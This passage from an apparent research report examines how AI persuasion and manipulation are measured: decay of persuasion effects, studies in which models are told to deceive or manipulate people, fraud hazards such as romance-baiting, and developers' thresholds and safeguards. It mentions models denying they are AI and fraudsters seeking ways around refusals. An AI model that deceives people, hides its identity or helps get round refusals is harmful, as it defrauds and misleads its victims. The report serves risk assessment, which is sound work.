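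In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spliced rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. They still report a reduction of about 20% that persisted for two months. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The original paper's exact figures need some caution, but the finding looks sound.

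Political opinions do not seem to hold as well.

| Experiment | What people discussed | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | A conspiracy theory they believed | 16.8 points | No detectable loss after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policies | About 10 points | 36% to 42% after one month |
| Chen and colleagues | College tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13 points | 5 points after five weeks |
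| Lin and colleagues | Candidates for US president | 2.3 to 3.9 points | About a third after more than a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

(The estimate of a third comes from a referee's summary in the published peer reviews, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.)

It is unclear why conspiracy beliefs differ from political ones. Conspiracy beliefs rest on particular pieces of evidence, and someone who has seen that evidence refuted may have no reason to return to the belief. A person who changes their mind about immigration or tax, however, will soon hear the other side from politicians, newspapers and friends.

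Most of the change in belief seems to fade early, while a small part lasts much longer, so an assessor can't simply extend a one-month result to election day. If an effect shrank to 39% of its size each month, less than 1% would be left after five months, but the last row of the table shows about 15% left after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two British studies used different models and issues.

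### Newer models and expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments with the longest follow-up, which also tested some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The experiments matched British participants with either a human or a model, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. They could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance.

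Relative to a neutral chat, survey workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3. The models beat every human group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed their gap with the models to 4.1 points.

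The models' advantage disappeared when the researchers made them write as briefly and slowly as a debater. A model's normal reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Canvassers who normally speak to people face to face were also working in an unfamiliar medium, so the result does not establish that a chatbot would be more persuasive than they are in person.

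The same researchers also tested the canvassers on fundraising, which is closer to their job. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

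Newer chatbots also compare better with advertising. In 2025, the chatbot tested by Chen and colleagues was only as persuasive as a campaign video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A finding that chatbots are no better than existing methods can therefore be out of date within a year. However, the 2026 comparison leaves out the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

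### Choices that change the result

The same model can get very different scores depending on the control group. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions 10.5 points more than no persuasion did, but only 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation use information cards as the control, so their results are not directly comparable with either figure. A neutral conversation is the best control for measuring the total effect. To measure uplift, the control should be whatever the attacker would otherwise use, such as a video, a leaflet or a paid canvasser.

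The model's instructions also affect which threat an experiment represents. An experiment that tells the model to persuade represents use by a propagandist. A biased popular chatbot is a different threat, because its users ask ordinary questions and nobody has told them to expect an argument. *DeliberationBench* (2026) comes closer to that situation. In its experiment, people discussed one of 12 topics with one of six models, or were in a control group, and the researchers checked whether opinions moved as they had in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue at length. An assessor could test for an owner's bias by running the same design with and without a slanted hidden instruction.

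Researchers also have to decide whether to reveal that the partner is an AI. Lin's participants knew they were talking to an AI that would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A covert operation would hide both facts. Hiding the AI may make little difference, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that such conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought their partner was a person. Knowing about a motive may matter more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people believed it was politically biased. A campaign might therefore benefit more from hiding its sponsor than from hiding its use of AI.

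Finally, researchers can require people to stay in the conversation or let them leave. In the 2025 British experiments, participants had earned their fee after two turns but continued for seven on average. This is good evidence that they didn't find the conversation tedious, but they had already chosen to take a paid survey and passed a writing test. By contrast, fewer than 1% of those who saw Chen and colleagues' chatbot advertisement on Meta sent at least two messages.

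### From the survey to an election

Most differences between a survey and a campaign make the survey's effect too large, but some work the other way.

| Feature of the survey | Likely error | How a field trial could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participants pay attention | Too high | Recruit people as a campaign would and let them ignore the message |
| Nobody argues for the other side | Too high | Randomly give some people an opposing message, or run the trial during a live campaign |
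| People answer right after the conversation | Too high | Ask again near the date when they would vote |
| People guess what the researchers want | Too high | Use a separate survey or measure an act |
| People have only one conversation | Too low | Let them return over several weeks |
| People know that the AI has a side | Probably too low | Conceal its purpose and explain it afterwards |

Forced attention causes the largest error if someone applies the survey's result to a whole electorate. The estimate may be right for people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes, but they are a small and unusual group. The mass-persuasion formula accounts for this by keeping reach and average shift separate, provided that the shift is measured among people the campaign could reach.

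The size of the error from leaving out opponents is harder to estimate. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a theory. But opponents will not reach everyone, and a false story may spread before anyone answers it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested quick replies in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The study involved 789 American adults, and those with conspiratorial views had a five-turn conversation with a model. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations can reduce belief while the theories are still emerging. A useful experiment for an assessor would randomise whether a correction arrives and how late.

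The effect of a conversation can fade, but repetition might strengthen it. In the 2026 British study, the effect on the day of the conversation was almost seven times as large as the effect ten months later, so measuring only on that day would have overstated the lasting effect. But someone who uses a chatbot every day might hear the same slant hundreds of times, and no experiment described here tested whether the effects add up or people stop listening.

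A field trial could measure several of these things together, but the obvious design needs too many participants to be practical. In that design, researchers randomly choose who sees an advertisement for a political chatbot and later survey everyone, including those who ignored it. If 0.9% of the people shown the advertisement open a conversation and those people shift by a lasting 5 points, the average shift in that group is 0.045 points. Detecting that would take about five million people in each group.

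Randomising people after they open the chatbot is much cheaper. Half would talk to a version that argues for a policy and half to one that discusses something neutral. The comparison is fair because both groups responded to the same advertisement. To detect a 5-point shift, 390 people in each group would be enough. At the same response rate, the researchers would have to show the advertisement to about 87,000 people, plus more to replace those who don't answer the later survey. They could then multiply the shift by the response rate to estimate the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement.

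A trial should measure an outcome as close as possible to the harm in the threat model. In the United States, public records show who voted, so researchers can check turnout without relying on self-reports. The records do not show which candidate a person chose, so a trial about candidates still needs a survey, preferably one with no visible connection to the chatbot.

A realistic trial could also affect a real election. Assigning equal numbers of people to each side's chatbot would reduce the risk but not remove it, because one chatbot may be more persuasive than the other, as the pro-Harris one was. Testing persuasion on a minor local policy that is not on any ballot would be safer, although people may be easier to persuade on a subject they have hardly thought about.

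Such a trial takes months, and developers now replace their models faster than that. One solution is to run the field trial and a standard survey with the same model, divide the field effect by the survey effect, and multiply later models' survey results by that fraction. If the model shifts beliefs by 10 points in the survey and 2 in the field trial, a later model that shifts them by 12 in the survey would have an estimated field effect of 2.4 points. This assumes that the fraction stays the same, so researchers would have to repeat the field trial when people's use of chatbots changes.

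## Whether one test can stand in for the other

Opinion surveys are much easier to run than realistic fraud tests. If the models that are best at changing opinions were also the best at deceiving individuals, a developer could estimate both risks from the survey alone. Nobody seems to have checked this with human participants and many models. The nearest evidence, mostly from simulated conversations, suggests that the survey would not work as a substitute for the fraud test.

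### The skills each hazard needs

| Skill | Romance-baiting | Executive impersonation | Mass persuasion | Does a typical opinion survey measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent conversation over many turns | Essential | Useful on a live call | Essential for chatbots, unnecessary for posts | Yes |
| Reading the target | Essential | Useful for choosing whom to approach | Helps a little | Partly |
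| Marshalling facts | Mainly for the investment pitch | For research on the company | Essential | Yes |
| Sustaining a false identity | Essential, for weeks | Essential, for a call | Only for covert accounts | No |
| Memory over weeks | Essential | Rarely needed | For long-running personas | No |
| Synthetic voice or video | Useful for short calls | Essential in the Arup case | Optional | No |

Fluent conversation is the skill that tests of deception and persuasion most often share, but it does little to distinguish current models because almost all of them have it. So two tests can both depend on it and still rank models differently.

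Persuasion and fraud also both require reading the target, but this is harder in fraud. Someone arguing about tax policy has to notice which objection matters to the listener. A fraudster also has to keep track of what the victim wrongly believes and what might make them suspicious. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the target's false belief as a sub-goal in the deceiver's plan, and an honest persuader does not need this sub-goal.

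Memory and voice often come from software around the language model, as memory did in the week-long WhatsApp trial. A fraudster's system could therefore improve greatly while the underlying model's score on an opinion survey stayed the same.

### One capability or several

There are good reasons to expect that targeted deception and mass persuasion depend on a common capability. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, treats persuasion as one of the skills a model needs to carry out a deception, so progress in persuasion should make models better at both. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues against expert humans, AI beat professional canvassers at both raising money and changing opinions, and people who discussed a donation with it rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that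 were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied. A model that argues well from true facts may therefore need little extra skill to argue well from false claims.

The same experiments also contain evidence against the idea that a single capability underlies both targeted deception and mass persuasion. The models' advantage over coached debaters depended on writing long messages quickly, which would be of little use in a romance scam conducted by text message. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave the model a different approach for fundraising than for policy, telling it to explain what a donation would achieve.

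### One model in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues tested how well results for one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, carry over from one topic to another. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. About a third of the participants talked to a version instructed to manipulate them, and another third to a version given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive anyone. The rest read information cards that favoured one side.

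| Domain | What people decided | Action in principle | Action involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a $3 bonus |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake a $1 bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Which of two food supplements they preferred | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

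The amounts are for American participants. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the organisations asking for donations, and told participants the truth at the end.

Compared with the cards, the model did best in finance and worst in health. In finance, both versions strengthened beliefs, changed minds and persuaded people to stake their bonus significantly more often than the cards did. In public policy, both versions changed beliefs and won more signatures, but not significantly more donations. In health, neither version had a significant effect on what people did, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

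Akbulut and colleagues conclude that no domain is a strong predictor of another. King summarises the result as "success in one domain does not predict success in another". This is a good reason to test a model in every domain where it could do serious harm, but it doesn't show whether one test can stand in for another, which depends on how scores vary across models. If every model scored exactly ten points higher in finance than in health, the two domains would give different results, but a model's health score would predict its finance score perfectly. An experiment with one model can't distinguish that situation from one in which the scores are unrelated.

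The health result may also reflect how persuasive the cards were more than how persuasive the model was. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, and they were unusually persuasive. If the model gets 40% of people to act, its odds ratio relative to the cards falls from 2 to 1.2 when the cards get 35% to act instead of 25%.

In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's beliefs or actions. Across all three domains, the manipulative instructions made the model clearly more effective only at strengthening beliefs about finance and changing minds about health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change,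 perhaps because the model used them when people were already resisting.

Indian participants were less likely than participants elsewhere to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to commit to an action. This comparison pools the different groups within each country, so it doesn't show whether the model's advantage over the cards also differed by country. Still, this is another case where a measure of belief would have been a poor guide to action.

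The finance result is poor evidence about investment fraud because the task was quite different. Participants thought they were testing an investment platform for researchers, and both funds looked legitimate. People who moved money from the safe fund to the risky one changed their minds about an investment without having to trust a stranger with their savings. None of the nine studies involved romance or companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest as a subject for future work, and all of them used only text. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and the ability to act as an agent.

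### True answers and false ones

Mass persuasion, unlike fraud, doesn't require falsehood, so it matters whether a model that persuades people of the truth can also persuade them of lies. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested truthful and deceptive persuasion in the same conversations. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right or wrong answer.

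| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude beat the humans at both tasks, which supports the idea of a common capability. It lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when deceiving them and raised it by 12.2 when informing them, but people already got 70% right alone, so they had much less room to improve than to get worse. Claude eliminated about 41% of the errors people made alone and turned about 22% of their correct answers into wrong ones. By this measure, it was much better at informing people than at deceiving them.

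Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on. At the start, people chose the answer it argued for about 13 percentage points more often than they did with human persuaders, and this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After people had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The human persuaders showed no such drop.

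A liar has to stay believable after the first lie, which a single conversation about policy doesn't test. Staying believable was probably harder in the quiz than in a romance scam, because participants had been warned that their partner's input might not help and could compare its claims with what they knew. In the WhatsApp trial, people kept trusting an AI friend for a week.

In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 persuaded people of wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the first experiment. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, people followed DeepSeek 91.9% of the time and the humans 89.8%, which was not a significant difference. Both rates were so close to 100% that a test of truthful persuasion could hardly have shown a difference between DeepSeek and the humans.

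An older test shows the opposite pattern. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports how far Google's models and human persuaders could shift people's beliefs about simple facts. When they argued for the correct answer, the humans and all four models scored between 18% and 22%. When they argued for the wrong answer, the humans scored 23%, the best model 9%, and Gemma 2 had no effect. A developer who tested only truthful persuasion would have concluded that these models were as dangerous as people. The human figures are imprecise (plus or minus 14 percentage points for the wrong answers), but Gemma 2's weakness at deception was statistically significant.

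### Fifteen models on nine tests

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) come closest to a direct answer in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, which ranged from small open models to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini played the target wherever a test needed one. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

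Eight of the tests gave consistent results when the researchers checked them for noise. The average correlation between pairs of these tests was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for the remaining noise. In the table, general ability means the models' scores on two standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

| What the model has to do | Type of persuasion | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with the average ranking on the other tests |
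|---|---|---|---|
| Win support for a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Talk someone into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Get someone to say a secret word without noticing | Manipulative | 0.58 | 0.52 |
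| Get money as a con artist (MakeMePay) | Manipulative | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Convince someone of a false fact | Manipulative | −0.57 | −0.37 |

The five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56 on average). The three tests of manipulation had almost no correlation with those five (0.06) or with one another (0.03). With only eight tests, this division could be a coincidence. But the political test, which most resembles an opinion survey, ranked the models almost exactly as a test of general ability would, while success at the con-artist game was unrelated to general ability.

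Refusals explain part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones. It refused every secret-word game and almost every attempt to play the con artist, and each refusal scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused to defend a false claim, but in 64% of its answers it corrected the claim instead. When it defended one, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Counting only the answers that defended the false claim raised this test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

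Some capable models scored badly because they refused to cooperate, so a common capability is more plausible than the raw scores suggest. A fraudster would look for a model that cooperates or for a way around the refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can measure ability alone by testing a model before its final safety training. But refusals explain only part of the weak correlation between tests, because excluding them raised the average across all eight tests only to 0.34.

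The tests disagreed most about frontier models, which are regulators' main concern. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, but zero among the five frontier models. Five models are too few for a firm estimate. Still, most of the agreement seems to come from very weak models doing badly at nearly everything, which doesn't help in judging a new frontier model.

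These tests all involved attempts to persuade another AI model, and none lasted longer than a short conversation. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model gave similar rankings on the two tests where the researchers tried it (correlations of 0.77 and 0.83), but that doesn't show that people would respond the same way.

How often models attempt manipulation also seems to depend on the task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six models in five simulated tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate over false claims was the least manipulative when selling a product, and the correlation between those two tasks was −0.54. With only six models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.94 to 0.48. Most of the tasks measured how often models attempted manipulation, so they do not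 show whether a person would have believed the model.

### The experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could find out whether an opinion survey can replace a fraud test by running both on many models, with people as the targets, and correlating the scores. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* supplies some of the data on political opinions, but there seem to be no matching results for fraud.

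The number of models matters as much as the number of people. For a correlation r measured on n models, an approximate 95% interval comes from converting r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converting both ends back. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.74. The interval for the correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.89, so the two tests could be unrelated or almost interchangeable.

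| Models tested | 95% interval if the measured correlation is 0.6 | 95% interval if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The formula treats the models as independent, but models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so ten models from three companies would give an even wider interval.

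Even a true correlation of 0.6 would be too low for one test to replace the other. If fraud scores follow a bell curve, a model has about a 16% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average. Learning that the model has an average score on the opinion survey would reduce that chance only to 11%. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance would fall to about 1%, and the survey would be a useful substitute.

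Noise in the tests makes the correlation look smaller than it is:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two runs of the same test. If the opinion survey has a reliability of 0.9 and the fraud test only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.9 between them will be measured as about 0.6. Researchers who used small fraud tests could therefore reject a good substitute.

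The fraud test would need enough people per model to measure differences between models reliably. Suppose the share of people who install an app at a model's request averages 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between models. Testing each model on 22 people, as many as completed the WhatsApp trial, gives a reliability of about 0.4. Testing each on 100 people raises it to about 0.75, but a test of fifteen models would then need 1,500 people to chat for a week.

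The two tests could also correlate highly only because more capable models do better at both. A standard benchmark would then predict fraud just as well, and the opinion survey would add nothing. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the political test and the one about eating less meat, but it fell to −0.01 after they removed the effect of general ability. Researchers should therefore check whether adding the survey improves a prediction of fraud based on ability alone, especially among the strongest models.

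Two tests can also agree because they share a format, even if they measure different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly, and some benchmarks agreed more closely with others of the same format than with others on the same subject. One well-known measure of bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias.

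A fraud test and an opinion survey may agree only because they share a method. Measuring each hazard by two methods, for example with simulated targets and with people, would help detect this. If the two tests agree only when both use GPT-4.1 mini as the target, they may be measuring how well a model persuades GPT-4.1 mini. The opinion survey would be a credible substitute if it predicted the results of the fraud test on people about as well as a second fraud test does. Until someone shows that it does, a high survey score is a reason to test a model for fraud sooner, but models with low scores still need the fraud test.

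## Setting thresholds and choosing safeguards

A test score can guide a decision only if the developer has decided in advance which score would change its plans. A model reaches Google's danger level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company still calls this level exploratory. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

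### The decision on Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers checked whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

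Google DeepMind also counted manipulative cues in these conversations and in simulated ones. Gemini 3 Pro used more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Both models beat the flashcards on most measures of efficacy, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The results did not come near the alert threshold, so the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the danger level. It based this conclusion mainly on efficacy, because the danger level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. The text of the report does not give the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how far below it the results were.

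Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, object that Google DeepMind's study was too small. The odds that a participant switched sides more than doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the error bars covered almost the entire chart. Kowal and colleagues argue that Gemini 3 Pro is most likely more persuasive and that Google DeepMind had too little data to show it. A doubling is the best single estimate from that measure, but the study used several measures, and one of them could easily double by chance.

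Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of people switch sides after reading flashcards, 9.5% after talking to the old model and 17.4% after talking to the new one. Relative to flashcards, the odds ratios are 2 for the old model and 4 for the new one. Reliably detecting the difference between the models takes about 290 people per model, by the formula used earlier for fraud tests. If Google DeepMind split its 421 chatbot users evenly between two models, it had about 210 for each.

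Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide slow growth. If each release raised the odds by 20%, a study of this size would probably never find a significant difference between consecutive releases, even though five releases together would raise the odds 2.5-fold. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the flashcards, avoids this problem.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes threat models and independent outside tests. Other developers also assess harmful manipulation, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups it with weapons and cyberattacks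 as a dual-use capability.

### What an odds ratio leaves out

If 10 out of 100 people sign a petition after reading flashcards, the odds of signing are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 3.6 raises the odds to 0.4, so about 29 people in 100 sign after talking to the model. Multiplying the 10 signers by 3.6 would give 36, which is too high. The size of the error depends on how many people would have signed anyway.

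| Sign after reading flashcards | Sign after talking to the model (odds ratio 3.6) | Additional people per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 28.6% | 18.6 |
| 50% | 78.3% | 28.3 |
| 90% | 97.0% | 7.0 |

The same score can therefore mean two or three additional people per hundred in one case and 28 in another. The published 3.6 is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of several noisy results.

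To estimate expected harm from an odds ratio, an assessor also needs to know how many people the model would reach in a real attack, how much harm each changed mind or payment would cause, and what the attacker would have achieved without the model. A flashcard baseline doesn't help with the last of these, because an attacker without the model wouldn't rely on flashcards.

### Converting a score into fraud losses

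For fraud, the additional loss is the difference between two totals:

additional loss = (N₁ × p₁ × V₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × V₀)

N is the number of people approached, p is the share who pay, and V is the average loss per victim. A 1 marks values with the model, and a 0 marks values without it. The figures below are invented.

| Scenario (illustrative) | People approached | Share who pay | Average loss | Total loss |
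|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10,000 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $1.0 million |
| Model is more persuasive | 10,000 | 0.6% | $20,000 | $1.2 million |
| Model is no more persuasive, but cheap | 30,000 | 0.3% | $20,000 | $1.8 million |

In the last row, low costs lead the fraudsters to approach less promising people. The share of targets who pay falls, giving an odds ratio of 0.6, but losses rise by 80%. An assessor who looked only at the success rate would think the model had made the fraud less dangerous.

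If 50 gangs each took an additional $800,000, the total harm would be $40 million, although no single gang's takings or victim's loss would look catastrophic. A threshold for fraud should therefore apply to the total additional losses over a period such as a year, across all the groups likely to use the model.

### Converting a score into a changed election

An election result changes only if the campaign moves the margin by more than the losing candidate's deficit. Let M be the lead, in percentage points, that the attacker's candidate would have without the campaign, and Δ the amount that the campaign adds to it. The campaign changes the winner only if

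−Δ < M < 0

Nobody knows M before the votes are counted, so an assessor must use a forecast. The table assumes forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The first row uses the worked example for mass persuasion, in which a campaign moved the margin by 4,000 votes out of seven million.

| Points added to the margin | Chance of changing the winner in an even race | Chance if the candidate is expected to lose by 8 points |
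|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 34% | 14% |

For a small shift in the margin, the chance of changing an election result rises roughly in proportion to the shift, much as fraud losses rise with the number of victims. But the same campaign is more than seven times as likely to change the result of an even race as that of a lopsided one, and persuasion tests can't predict how close a race will be. The risk also grows with the number of races. If operators used a model in 100 even races and moved each margin by 0.06 points, the expected number of changed results would be 0.6. There is no agreed monetary value for the harm from one changed result, so the developer has to decide what probability of causing it is tolerable.

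The shift is the least certain part of the calculation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. This is a good reason not to put a survey result directly into the table, although a shift of 0.06 points would be too small to detect in any election. An assessor also should not assume that each persuaded person goes on to persuade others. Costello and colleagues had participants write mock social media posts after a conversation with a model. A model that had promoted a conspiracy theory had little effect on what they wrote, while one that had argued against the theory had a large effect.

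### Where to put the alert threshold

Google calls the gap between its alert threshold and its danger level a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the danger level. The gap has to be wide enough to cover the progress expected in that time, and it should also cover errors in the test:

alert threshold = danger level − expected progress before the next test − margin of error

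Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if 30% of people install an app at its request, and expects that rate to rise by 8 percentage points between tests. A test on 100 people has a margin of error of about 7 points at the relevant rates, so the alert threshold should be 15%. With 400 people, the margin is about 4 points and the threshold can be 18%. Smaller tests require a lower threshold, which will cause more false alarms.

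An alert should lead to a harder test, as it did when Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity skills. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulated whole attacks. It completed none, so the company concluded that the model was below the danger level but kept its safeguards in place. For manipulation, the harder test could be a field trial or a week-long conversation, either of which would be too expensive to run on every model. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the danger level, it treats the model as if it had.

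The cybersecurity work also offers a better way to assess fraud than an odds ratio. Google DeepMind asked experts what each stage of a major cyberattack costs and how far AI could reduce that cost, then used the estimates to interpret its tests. The same method would suit romance-baiting, where AI can help scammers more by making conversations cheaper than by making them better.

In version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear at lower levels of capability. Such a level would suit fraud, which does a lot of damage through individual losses that are far from severe by the framework's standards. The Gemini 4 Argon report assesses tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for loss of control, but for manipulation it assesses only the critical level.

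### Which safeguards work against which hazard

| Safeguard | Romance-baiting | Executive impersonation | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Weak, because friendly chat looks harmless | Useful if the request names the person to imitate | Useful against requests for fake personas; weak against ordinary political text |
| Disclosure of AI identity | Useful only if the model talks to the victim directly | Little use if the fraudster controls the voice software | Useful against automated personas |
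| Account monitoring | Can reveal one user running many courtships | Little to see, because few messages are needed | Can link accounts that work together |
| Payment delays and call-back checks | Useful if the victim already has doubts | Strong | None |
| Provenance marks | Can expose generated photographs | Limited on a live call | Can label images, but not copied text |
| Limits on political use | None | None | Stop customers who are open about their purpose |

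In a call-back check, an employee confirms a payment by phoning the person who supposedly ordered it, using a number the company already has. This would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. Because those transfers were spread over a week, even a delay of a day or two could have saved some of the money. A delay helps less when the victim trusts the fraudster, as the retired sportswriter did, though a bank stopped one scam payment by the retired physician in the phishing study. Payment checks work whether or not the fraudster used AI, and regardless of which model was used.

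Provenance marks are hidden signals or signed records showing that an AI tool made a file. They work only if the tool adds the mark, nobody removes it, and the recipient's software checks for it. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no mark. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a photograph is real, and people who rely on marks may trust unmarked fakes more than they did before.

Disclosure has a similar weakness, since models playing a human character often deny being AI. And when a worker pastes a model's drafts into a chat, the victim can't ask the model whether it is AI, so even a model that always told the truth would not protect them.

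Limits on political use involve a harder trade-off. A developer could forbid customers from using its model for campaigning, but this would stop a party that follows the rules from using the model to present accurate arguments to voters, while a covert operator would not mention politics when signing up. A narrower rule against invented voters and imitations of real candidates would still let honest campaigners use the model. Neither rule restrains a company that slants its own chatbot. To detect that, outside auditors would have to compare the chatbot's answers about rival parties.

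### Why filters missed romance-baiting

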